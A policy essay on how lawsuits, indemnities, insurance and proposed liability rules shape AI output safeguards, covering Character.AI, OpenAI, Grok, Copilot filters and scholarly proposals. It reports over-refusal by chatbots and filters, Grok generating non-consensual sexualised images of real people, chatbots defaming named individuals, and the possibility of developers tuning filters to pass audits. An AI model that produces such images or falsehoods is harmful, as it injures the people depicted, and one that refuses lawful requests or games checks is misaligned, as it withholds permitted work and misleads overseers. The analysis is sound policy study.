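Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company announced new safety measures the same week, including a reminder after an hour of use and changes to the model for users under 18. It had already begun showing a suicide prevention message when users typed certain phrases. In December, days after two more families sued in Texas, it described a separate model for teenagers. Building such a model takes more than a few days, so the company must have started work on it before the second suit.

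The largest change came in October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, when Character.AI said it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. Two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. By restricting minors' use, Character.AI gave up some of its audience and stopped harmless uses, such as a teenager inventing a fantasy story with a character.

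OpenAI also added safeguards after being sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company on 26 August. OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It released parental controls 34 days after the suit and said it would build a system to estimate users' ages. The family later alleged that OpenAI had earlier weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm. If so, the risk of a suit hadn't been enough to keep the stronger rules in place.

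In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He promised to relax the rules for adults. His statement is unusually direct evidence from a developer of over-refusal and of commercial pressure to loosen safeguards.

### Sexualised images and the 48-hour rule

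At the end of 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some of the pictures showed children. Regulators in several countries demanded answers in early January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

On 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers request images on the platform, which reduced the number of images but not necessarily their harm. Five days later, after the British regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing and would block such images where they were illegal.

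That last promise links the safeguard closely to the law. A company responding only to advertisers' complaints would have little reason to vary its rules to match each country's criminal code. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts, even when they said the person hadn't consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

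The rivals' refusals are the closest thing to a control group in these episodes. All four companies faced much the same laws, so the law can't explain why Grok blocked so much less. xAI had advertised Grok's looser rules, so a stricter filter would have reduced Grok's appeal more than its rivals'.

The US Take It Down Act applies mainly after an image is online. It became law in May 2025 and immediately criminalized publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for removing these images within 48 hours of a request, and they must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

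X had no duty under the removal rule when Grok's images spread in January, although users who posted them could already face prosecution. The rule gives platforms a reason to hire people to handle removal requests and to use hashes to find copies, but it doesn't require developers to stop their models from making the images. It may not cover a separate image generator that shows each result to only one user.

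The Act also gives platforms an incentive to remove too much. They aren't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, and the person who posted it can't file a counter-notice under the Act.

### Blocking people's names

Defamation suits against developers have produced few large payments, and some of the safeguards have been correspondingly crude. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the scheme. Hood threatened to sue but didn't. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of printing his name or those of several other people, including a law professor it had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

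Blocking a name costs a developer almost nothing and prevents the model from repeating false statements about that person. It also blocks true statements about the person and about everyone else with the same name. OpenAI said its software had flagged one of the blocked names, David Mayer, by mistake.

OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's suit in 2025 partly because it had done more than block names. The Georgia judge found no negligence, citing the company's work to reduce false answers and its warnings to users.

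Google restricted access to its Gemma model after a threat from a politician rather than a plaintiff. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote that the model had generated a false sexual assault allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try the model, but developers could still use it in their own software. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer factual questions from the public.

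### Indemnities that depend on filters

Contracts can change who has a reason to install or use a safeguard. When GitHub launched a business version of Copilot in December 2022, a month after the programmers' suit, it promised to defend customers against intellectual property claims. The promise covered up to $500,000 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. It didn't apply if the customer had changed the suggested code, failed to review it sensibly, or left any of Copilot's filters off.

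Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 customers with the filter off faces a $400,000 claim each year. Turning the filter on halves that risk but blocks suggestions worth $300 a year to each customer.

| Contract | Customer's expected legal cost, filter off | Filter on | What the filter saves the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| Indemnity for everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
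| Indemnity only with the filter on | $400 | $0 | $400 |

Only the third contract makes the $300 filter worthwhile. An unconditional indemnity would be worse than none, because the customer would have no legal reason to use the filter. The condition also gives GitHub a reason to make the filter work well, since GitHub pays for the claims that remain.

The plaintiffs noted in June 2023 that GitHub had removed the original clause. GitHub later described a similar commitment to protect customers who block matching code. It then extended this protection to business customers who allow matches, provided they follow the licences that Copilot shows them. The extension lets companies use lawful code that a filter would have withheld. This approach works for code because so much of it carries a public licence and because, according to GitHub, Copilot can search billions of files within a limit of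 10 to 20 milliseconds.

An administrator can choose the filter setting for a whole organisation, according to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*. A single decision based on legal caution can therefore turn the filter on for thousands of programmers who might otherwise have left it off.

Microsoft attached similar conditions to its broader copyright promise in 2023. To get the protection, businesses that build services on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud must take certain measures, which for some products include filters for known text and code. So a deployer may install a safeguard because its supplier fears a legal threat, even if the deployer has never received one.

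Ordinary users seldom get these promises, and some companies' terms instead shift costs to users. Midjourney has warned in its terms that it will try to recover its costs from users who knowingly infringe. Few individuals could pay for a large copyright suit, so such a clause may deter some users but is a poor substitute for a filter.

### Licences in place of blocking

A licence can make a filter unnecessary for the works it covers. If a chatbot company pays publishers for the right to display lyrics, it no longer owes damages when the lyrics appear or loses customers by refusing to show them. In the earlier cost model, both L·e(s) and v·r(s) fall for those songs.

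A market for licensing songs and lyrics already exists. The music publishers say they have licensed works for training to two music start-ups, Udio and Klay Vision. They also license lyrics to websites and streaming services, so they have an idea of what to charge for displaying them. However, permission to train on a song doesn't automatically include permission to reproduce it.

Licences also tend to require safeguards. Udio got permission to use Universal's music but had to keep its customers' songs inside the service. Disney's planned licence for Sora excluded actors' faces and voices. A developer with many such contracts needs software that tracks what each owner allows, which may be more complicated than blocking everything.

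Small songwriters may get neither a licensing fee nor a filter that blocks outputs copying their songs. Negotiating with each one would be expensive, and a developer that has reached paid agreements with the largest publishers has less to fear from other rights holders.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance could weaken or strengthen the effect of liability. The chatbot firm in the earlier example faces damages of $100 for each unlawful output. If it bought full cover for a fixed premium, it would install no filter, because the insurer would pay all the damages. If the insurer charged firms with the moderate filter $7,000 less per million requests, the firm would buy that filter again.

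Insurers know too little about AI claims to price them precisely, and some avoid covering them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers had asked state regulators in 2025 to approve their own exclusions. A company whose policy has such an exclusion would itself have to pay for a chatbot's defamatory answer, so it has more reason to ask its supplier for an indemnity or a better filter.

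Ordinary insurance is too small to matter much for the largest developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person disputed the figure. Anthropic's settlement with authors was five times that amount, and the minimum award in the news publishers' suit would be 27 times that amount if every article counted.

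A few specialist firms test a model before insuring it. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has offered policies that pay when a chatbot performs much worse than it did in the initial test. This gives deployers a reason to measure errors, even though keeping the results can hurt them in a lawsuit. These policies are too new to have produced useful evidence about safeguards.

### How much was due to the law?

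Episodes like these exaggerate the effect of legal threats, because a lawsuit is more newsworthy when a new safeguard follows it. Several developers have faced serious claims and done little, or have loosened their safeguards.

Warner alleges in its complaint against Midjourney that the company had stopped users from animating some images of the studio's characters, then removed the block and told customers the change was an improvement. If that is accurate, Midjourney loosened a safeguard while Disney and Universal were suing it. In March 2025, while the news publishers' suits were pending, OpenAI released an image generator that let users redo their photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli. Copyright doesn't generally protect a style, so the legal risk was smaller than the publicity implied, but the release suggests that OpenAI had not become more cautious about everything.

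In May 2024, OpenAI also announced Media Manager, a tool that would let copyright owners say how they wanted OpenAI to use their works. By January 2025, OpenAI had given no further news of the tool, according to The Decoder. Media Manager was mainly about training, where OpenAI's legal exposure is greatest, so fear of liability alone should have been a strong reason to finish it. OpenAI may have thought that winning on fair use would make the tool unnecessary.

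Other safeguards had no obvious legal cause. In 2023 OpenAI designed its image model DALL·E 3 to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, even though copying a style is usually lawful. Artists had been angry about such imitations, and some had sued other developers. Willison compared versions of Anthropic's instructions for Claude and found that the company had greatly expanded the child-safety section with Claude Opus 4.7, though it was not a defendant in the suits over Character.AI and ChatGPT. Anthropic may have wanted to protect children, to avoid being sued itself, or to avoid a scandal that would drive away business customers.

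Developers rarely publish what they spend on output safeguards, so outsiders can see when a safeguard changed but not whether spending rose. The speed of a change gives a rough idea of its cost. Within days, OpenAI could block a name or Anthropic could add a paragraph of instructions. The costlier measures, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors and Suno's new models, came more than a year after the first lawsuits, and by then regulators or licence deals were also involved.

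A developer that announces a safeguard on the day it is sued may also have nearly finished it already. The suit could still have brought the release forward by weeks, which matters to teenagers using the service in the meantime, without increasing the developer's total spending on the safeguard.

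## Which liability rules have been proposed for generated output?

Developers have mostly been responding to laws written before generative models existed. Legal scholars have proposed several alternatives, which differ in who must act and what a firm gains by acting.

| Proposal | Who must do what | What the firm gets in return | Protection for lawful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI harbour" | Data suppliers, developers and deployers each meet their own duties | Immunity, in degrees | Complaint handling |
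| Duty after notice | Services open to the public block outputs that owners report | No liability unless it was careless | Filters block only obvious infringement |
| Reasonable design | Developers use any safeguard that is worth its cost | Protection from vicarious liability | Courts count the loss of usefulness |
| Strict liability | The firm whose system makes the copy pays | Nothing, however careful it was | None |
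| Courts and contracts | Depends on the judge or the contract | An indemnity, for some customers | Whatever customers demand |

### An "AI harbour"

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, propose adding a section to US copyright law with separate conditions for each kind of firm. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their datasets, reduce memorisation and watermark outputs. Deployers would filter outputs, handle complaints and have a policy on repeat infringers. A new "AI Division" of the US Copyright Office would certify and audit firms, and endorse technical standards that industry helps to write.

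Lin and Guan's design would have firms do most of the work before an output reaches the user, so it doesn't depend on deleting anything.

Copyright owners could object that a songwriter might recover nothing if a copied song got past the safeguards even though every firm had done its duty. They already make similar complaints about section 512, and the Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the section's balance was "askew", according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System*. The best reply is that section 512 leaves owners to find the copies, while the AI safe harbour would require firms to prevent them and auditors to check that they do.

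Users have more reason to worry, because a deployer could lose its immunity for filtering too little but would face no penalty under this proposal for filtering too much. Complaint handling would help users only if it covered complaints about refusals as well as infringement.

### Notices that change a filter

In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng, a doctoral researcher in Munich, proposes a duty under German tort law for chatbot companies to act on reports of copyright infringement. Companies wouldn't have to search for infringement themselves. Once a copyright owner or a trusted third party reported a specific output, the company would have to investigate and, if the output was unlawful, block it and anything substantially similar. For example, the company could add a song's chorus to its filter to block it in future conversations.

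Feng would demand more from riskier services. In a case from Hangzhou, China, a website let users train and share small add-ons for an image model. The basic model couldn't reliably draw the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but it could with one user's add-on, which anyone on the site could use. The court held that such a service could be liable even if no copyright owner had complained.

Feng would limit filters to obvious infringement and have people check the results where necessary, to protect lawful requests. A company that voluntarily looked for infringement wouldn't automatically be treated as knowing about it. That would help a developer in Anthropic's position, whose opponents used its guardrails as evidence that it knew about infringement.

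Anderson, writing as a law student at New York University, thinks notices would achieve almost nothing. An owner usually finds an infringing picture on some website, with no sign of which model made it. The original is in a private chat history, so the owner can't supply its address. Anderson concludes that a notice system would give developers an unearned liability shield.

Owners can partly avoid this problem by prompting the popular services themselves and reporting the results, as the music publishers can under their agreement with Anthropic. This works better for a large company like Universal than for a songwriter who can't afford investigators.

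False notices would also do more damage with chatbots than on a video site, because a false entry in a chatbot's filter could block a public-domain poem for every user, while a false claim on YouTube affects one video.

Feng argues that a provider should be liable only for failing to take care, because the AI system generates the output. This conflicts with recent German rulings, including the Munich court's November 2025 decision that held OpenAI directly responsible. An academic draft of a possible Chinese AI law recommends a stronger safe harbour for generative AI services, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*.

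### A test of reasonable design

Anderson proposes borrowing a test from product liability. A developer would be liable for contributory infringement if it had passed up a feasible safeguard that would have prevented infringement without making the model much less useful. The test would cover the developer's procedures as well as its software, including whether it attacks its own model to find weaknesses and cuts off repeat infringers. Refusing to let outside researchers study the model might even count against a developer.

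In the earlier chatbot example, the moderate filter prevents $7,000 of harm per million requests and costs society $1,400, including the cost of wrongful refusals. A firm without it would fail the test. Moving to the strict filter would prevent another $2,000 of harm but cost a further $12,600, so a firm could decline to do so without failing the test. This proposal handles wrongful refusals better than the others because a court has to weigh them before finding a developer liable.

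Anderson would like Congress to give developers that take reasonable precautions some protection from vicarious liability. At present, a developer that keeps control of its service, and can therefore improve its safeguards, is easier to sue than one that gives up control.

Judges may struggle to decide what was feasible when the technology changes every few months and developers keep their methods secret. Anderson also considers whether developers would avoid inventing safeguards for fear of having to use them. He finds this more plausible for copyright than for physical safety, because customers want safe products but some want infringing copies. However, outside firms already sell filters, so developers can't hold back the technology by not working on it.

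Anderson hoped that courts might adopt the test without waiting for Congress. *Cox* has since made that very unlikely by narrowing contributory liability. The proposed protection also covers only secondary liability, so it would be of little use if courts decided that developers make the copies themselves.

### Strict liability

In *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?*, Pager proposes holding the AI system directly liable whenever it was trained on a work and produced something substantially similar to it. He reasons that someone chose to assemble a library of copyrighted material and let users copy from it. Users would also be liable if they wrote a prompt intended to copy a particular work.

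Under this rule, nobody has to send a notice or define a reasonable filter. A developer can choose the cheapest mix of filtering, licensing and cleaner training data. Each new copy is a new infringement, so the rule doesn't depend on the model being able to delete earlier copies.

The main objection is that fear of liability makes firms too cautious. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers because sellers who were liable for books they had not read would stock fewer books, restricting what the public could read.

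In the chatbot example, though, the firm blocked too much only when damages far exceeded the harm. Strict liability could therefore work reasonably well if damages were close to the actual harm, but US statutory damages often aren't.

Courts could also reduce the penalty for developers that had tried hard to prevent infringing output. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes training a model to forget certain works. Average similarity to those works fell by about 70 percent, but a few outputs remained very close. Under a strict rule, those few would infringe, although the developer's effort might affect the remedy. Under other approaches, liability would depend on whether the remaining similarities were substantial, or whether the developer had made reasonable efforts.

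### Leaving it to courts and contracts

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Generative AI, Copyright Infringement, and Fair Use* (2025) argues that existing law is adequate and that copyright owners should be suing users rather than developers, because a model is a general-purpose tool, like a photocopier, and users decide what to make with it. Goodyear's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also favours existing law but would have courts decide in each case whether the user or the developer is responsible.

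If users were liable instead of developers, most copyright owners would have no defendant worth suing, and developers would have little legal reason to filter output. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* calls it "neither just nor effective" to hold users strictly liable for all infringement, since a model can copy a work that the user has never seen. It proposes instead that providers indemnify users who behave properly. But someone would have to establish who behaved properly, which could mean reconstructing every prompt and tool used to make a disputed song.

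Relying on courts also means different rules in different countries. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), a chatbot company may have to follow the law of the place where a user receives the output, even if it trained the model lawfully elsewhere. Supporters of the courts can reply that judges see real outputs before they make a rule, whereas a legislature has to guess which safeguards will still make sense in five years.

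The UK government has chosen not to change its liability rules for now. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the user, the provider and anyone who later deals in an infringing output may all be liable, depending on the circumstances. The government considers the present system effective and proposes no new regulator. In its online consultation, 41 percent of respondents said the current approach to liability for outputs didn't allow effective enforcement, 3 percent said it did, and the rest didn't answer. Most responses came from the creative industries, and many followed template letters, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

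The US Copyright Office has addressed outputs mainly as part of the fair use question. In May 2025 it said that guardrails that prevent infringing outputs make the third fair use factor, the amount taken, count less heavily against a developer. This gives developers an incentive to filter outputs but does not require them to. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) predicted another report on liability for infringement, but none appears to have followed.

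Recent American bills focus on training data. The U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026) would make developers notify the Copyright Office of the registered works they used. California's AB 412 would require them to document copyrighted training material and help owners learn whether a model used their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026). Such records could help a songwriter prove that a model had trained on a song, as Pager's rule requires, but blocking copies is not the main requirement of either bill.

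### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies people have downloaded or add a filter to them. Feng would therefore exempt such developers from installing output filters and from acting on notices. Feng would also exempt developers that supply models only to businesses, arguing that those businesses decide how to use the model and can better foresee what will go wrong. A developer that also ran a public chatbot would still have to filter the chatbot's output.

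The exemption leaves a gap when someone runs the model at home, because there is no deployer to install a filter or pay damages. It could also reward developers for giving up control. And it removes a legal reason for developers to take precautions that only they can take, such as removing duplicates from the training data.

The gap would be smaller if the exemption covered filters but not work done before release. The duty to reduce memorisation that Lin and Guan propose could apply to any developer, and so can the safeguard promise in the EU's copyright code. Open-weight models are also easier for outsiders to check for memorised text.

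Anderson's test would also apply to developers of open models. A plaintiff might argue that the reasonable alternative was not to release the model at all. Anderson would have the court weigh that alternative against what the public would lose. He sees benefits in open models, including outside scrutiny and easier entry for competitors.

Strict liability could be hardest on open developers. In the Getty case, the High Court accepted that a model could be an "article" imported into Britain, but only if people there could download it. If the appeal court rejects the judge's finding that the model contained no copies, publishing a model for download could create liability that running it on a foreign server would not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) similarly warns that if models contain copies, developers could be liable wherever they distribute them.

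### What small firms would pay

Certification and audits are largely fixed costs, so they would burden a start-up more than a large company. Lin and Guan's graduated scheme could set lower requirements for small firms, but copyright owners might object that a song is just as valuable when a start-up copies it. Regulators could instead certify the filter rather than each firm that rents it. A start-up using an approved filter at the recommended setting would then only have to show that it had left the filter on. Regulators would need to approve several suppliers to avoid protecting the first one from competition.

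Anderson's test could consider a firm's resources when deciding what was feasible, but a start-up would still have to pay lawyers to prove it. Strict liability avoids compliance paperwork but exposes firms to damages that could bankrupt them. That risk does little to make a firm careful if it couldn't pay the damages anyway.

Leaving liability unsettled also burdens small firms. The Foundation for American Innovation describes legal uncertainty as a tax that raises the cost of capital and protects incumbents. Large developers can afford years of litigation and offer indemnities that a start-up couldn't honour.

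### Ways to limit over-refusal

With a clear standard of care, a developer would know when it could stop tightening its filter. For example, a regulator could require services to block any run of 25 words from a listed song, and to block shorter passages only after an owner reported them. Any such number would soon look outdated. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* notes that new hacking techniques could make security inadequate even if it is adequate today. The regulator could revise the standard every year and judge conduct by the version in force when it occurred.

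Auditors would need to count both the unlawful copies a filter misses and the lawful requests it refuses. Suppose a million requests include 100 that would produce unlawful copies and 5,000 lawful ones that mention listed works. Filter A stops 95 percent of the copies but refuses 20 percent of those lawful requests. Filter B stops 90 percent and refuses 2 percent. At the earlier costs of $100 per missed copy and $2 per refused lawful request, A's mistakes cost society $2,500 and B's cost $1,200. An auditor who counted only missed copies would choose A. Developers might tune their filters to pass the test, so the auditor should keep some of the test requests secret and change them regularly.

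Users would also need a way to contest a refusal, and copyright owners would need a way to contest a rejected notice. Few users would appeal, but one successful appeal could remove a public-domain poem from the filter for everyone, so a few appeals from teachers or librarians might correct thousands of refusals.

Finally, a rule could make copyright owners pay for false claims, as De Chiara and colleagues recommend for notices that fail in court. This could deter songwriters with valid claims, so a legislator could limit the charge to careless or repeated errors. That would exempt a songwriter who made one honest mistake while still imposing heavy charges on an enforcement company that sent millions of unchecked claims.
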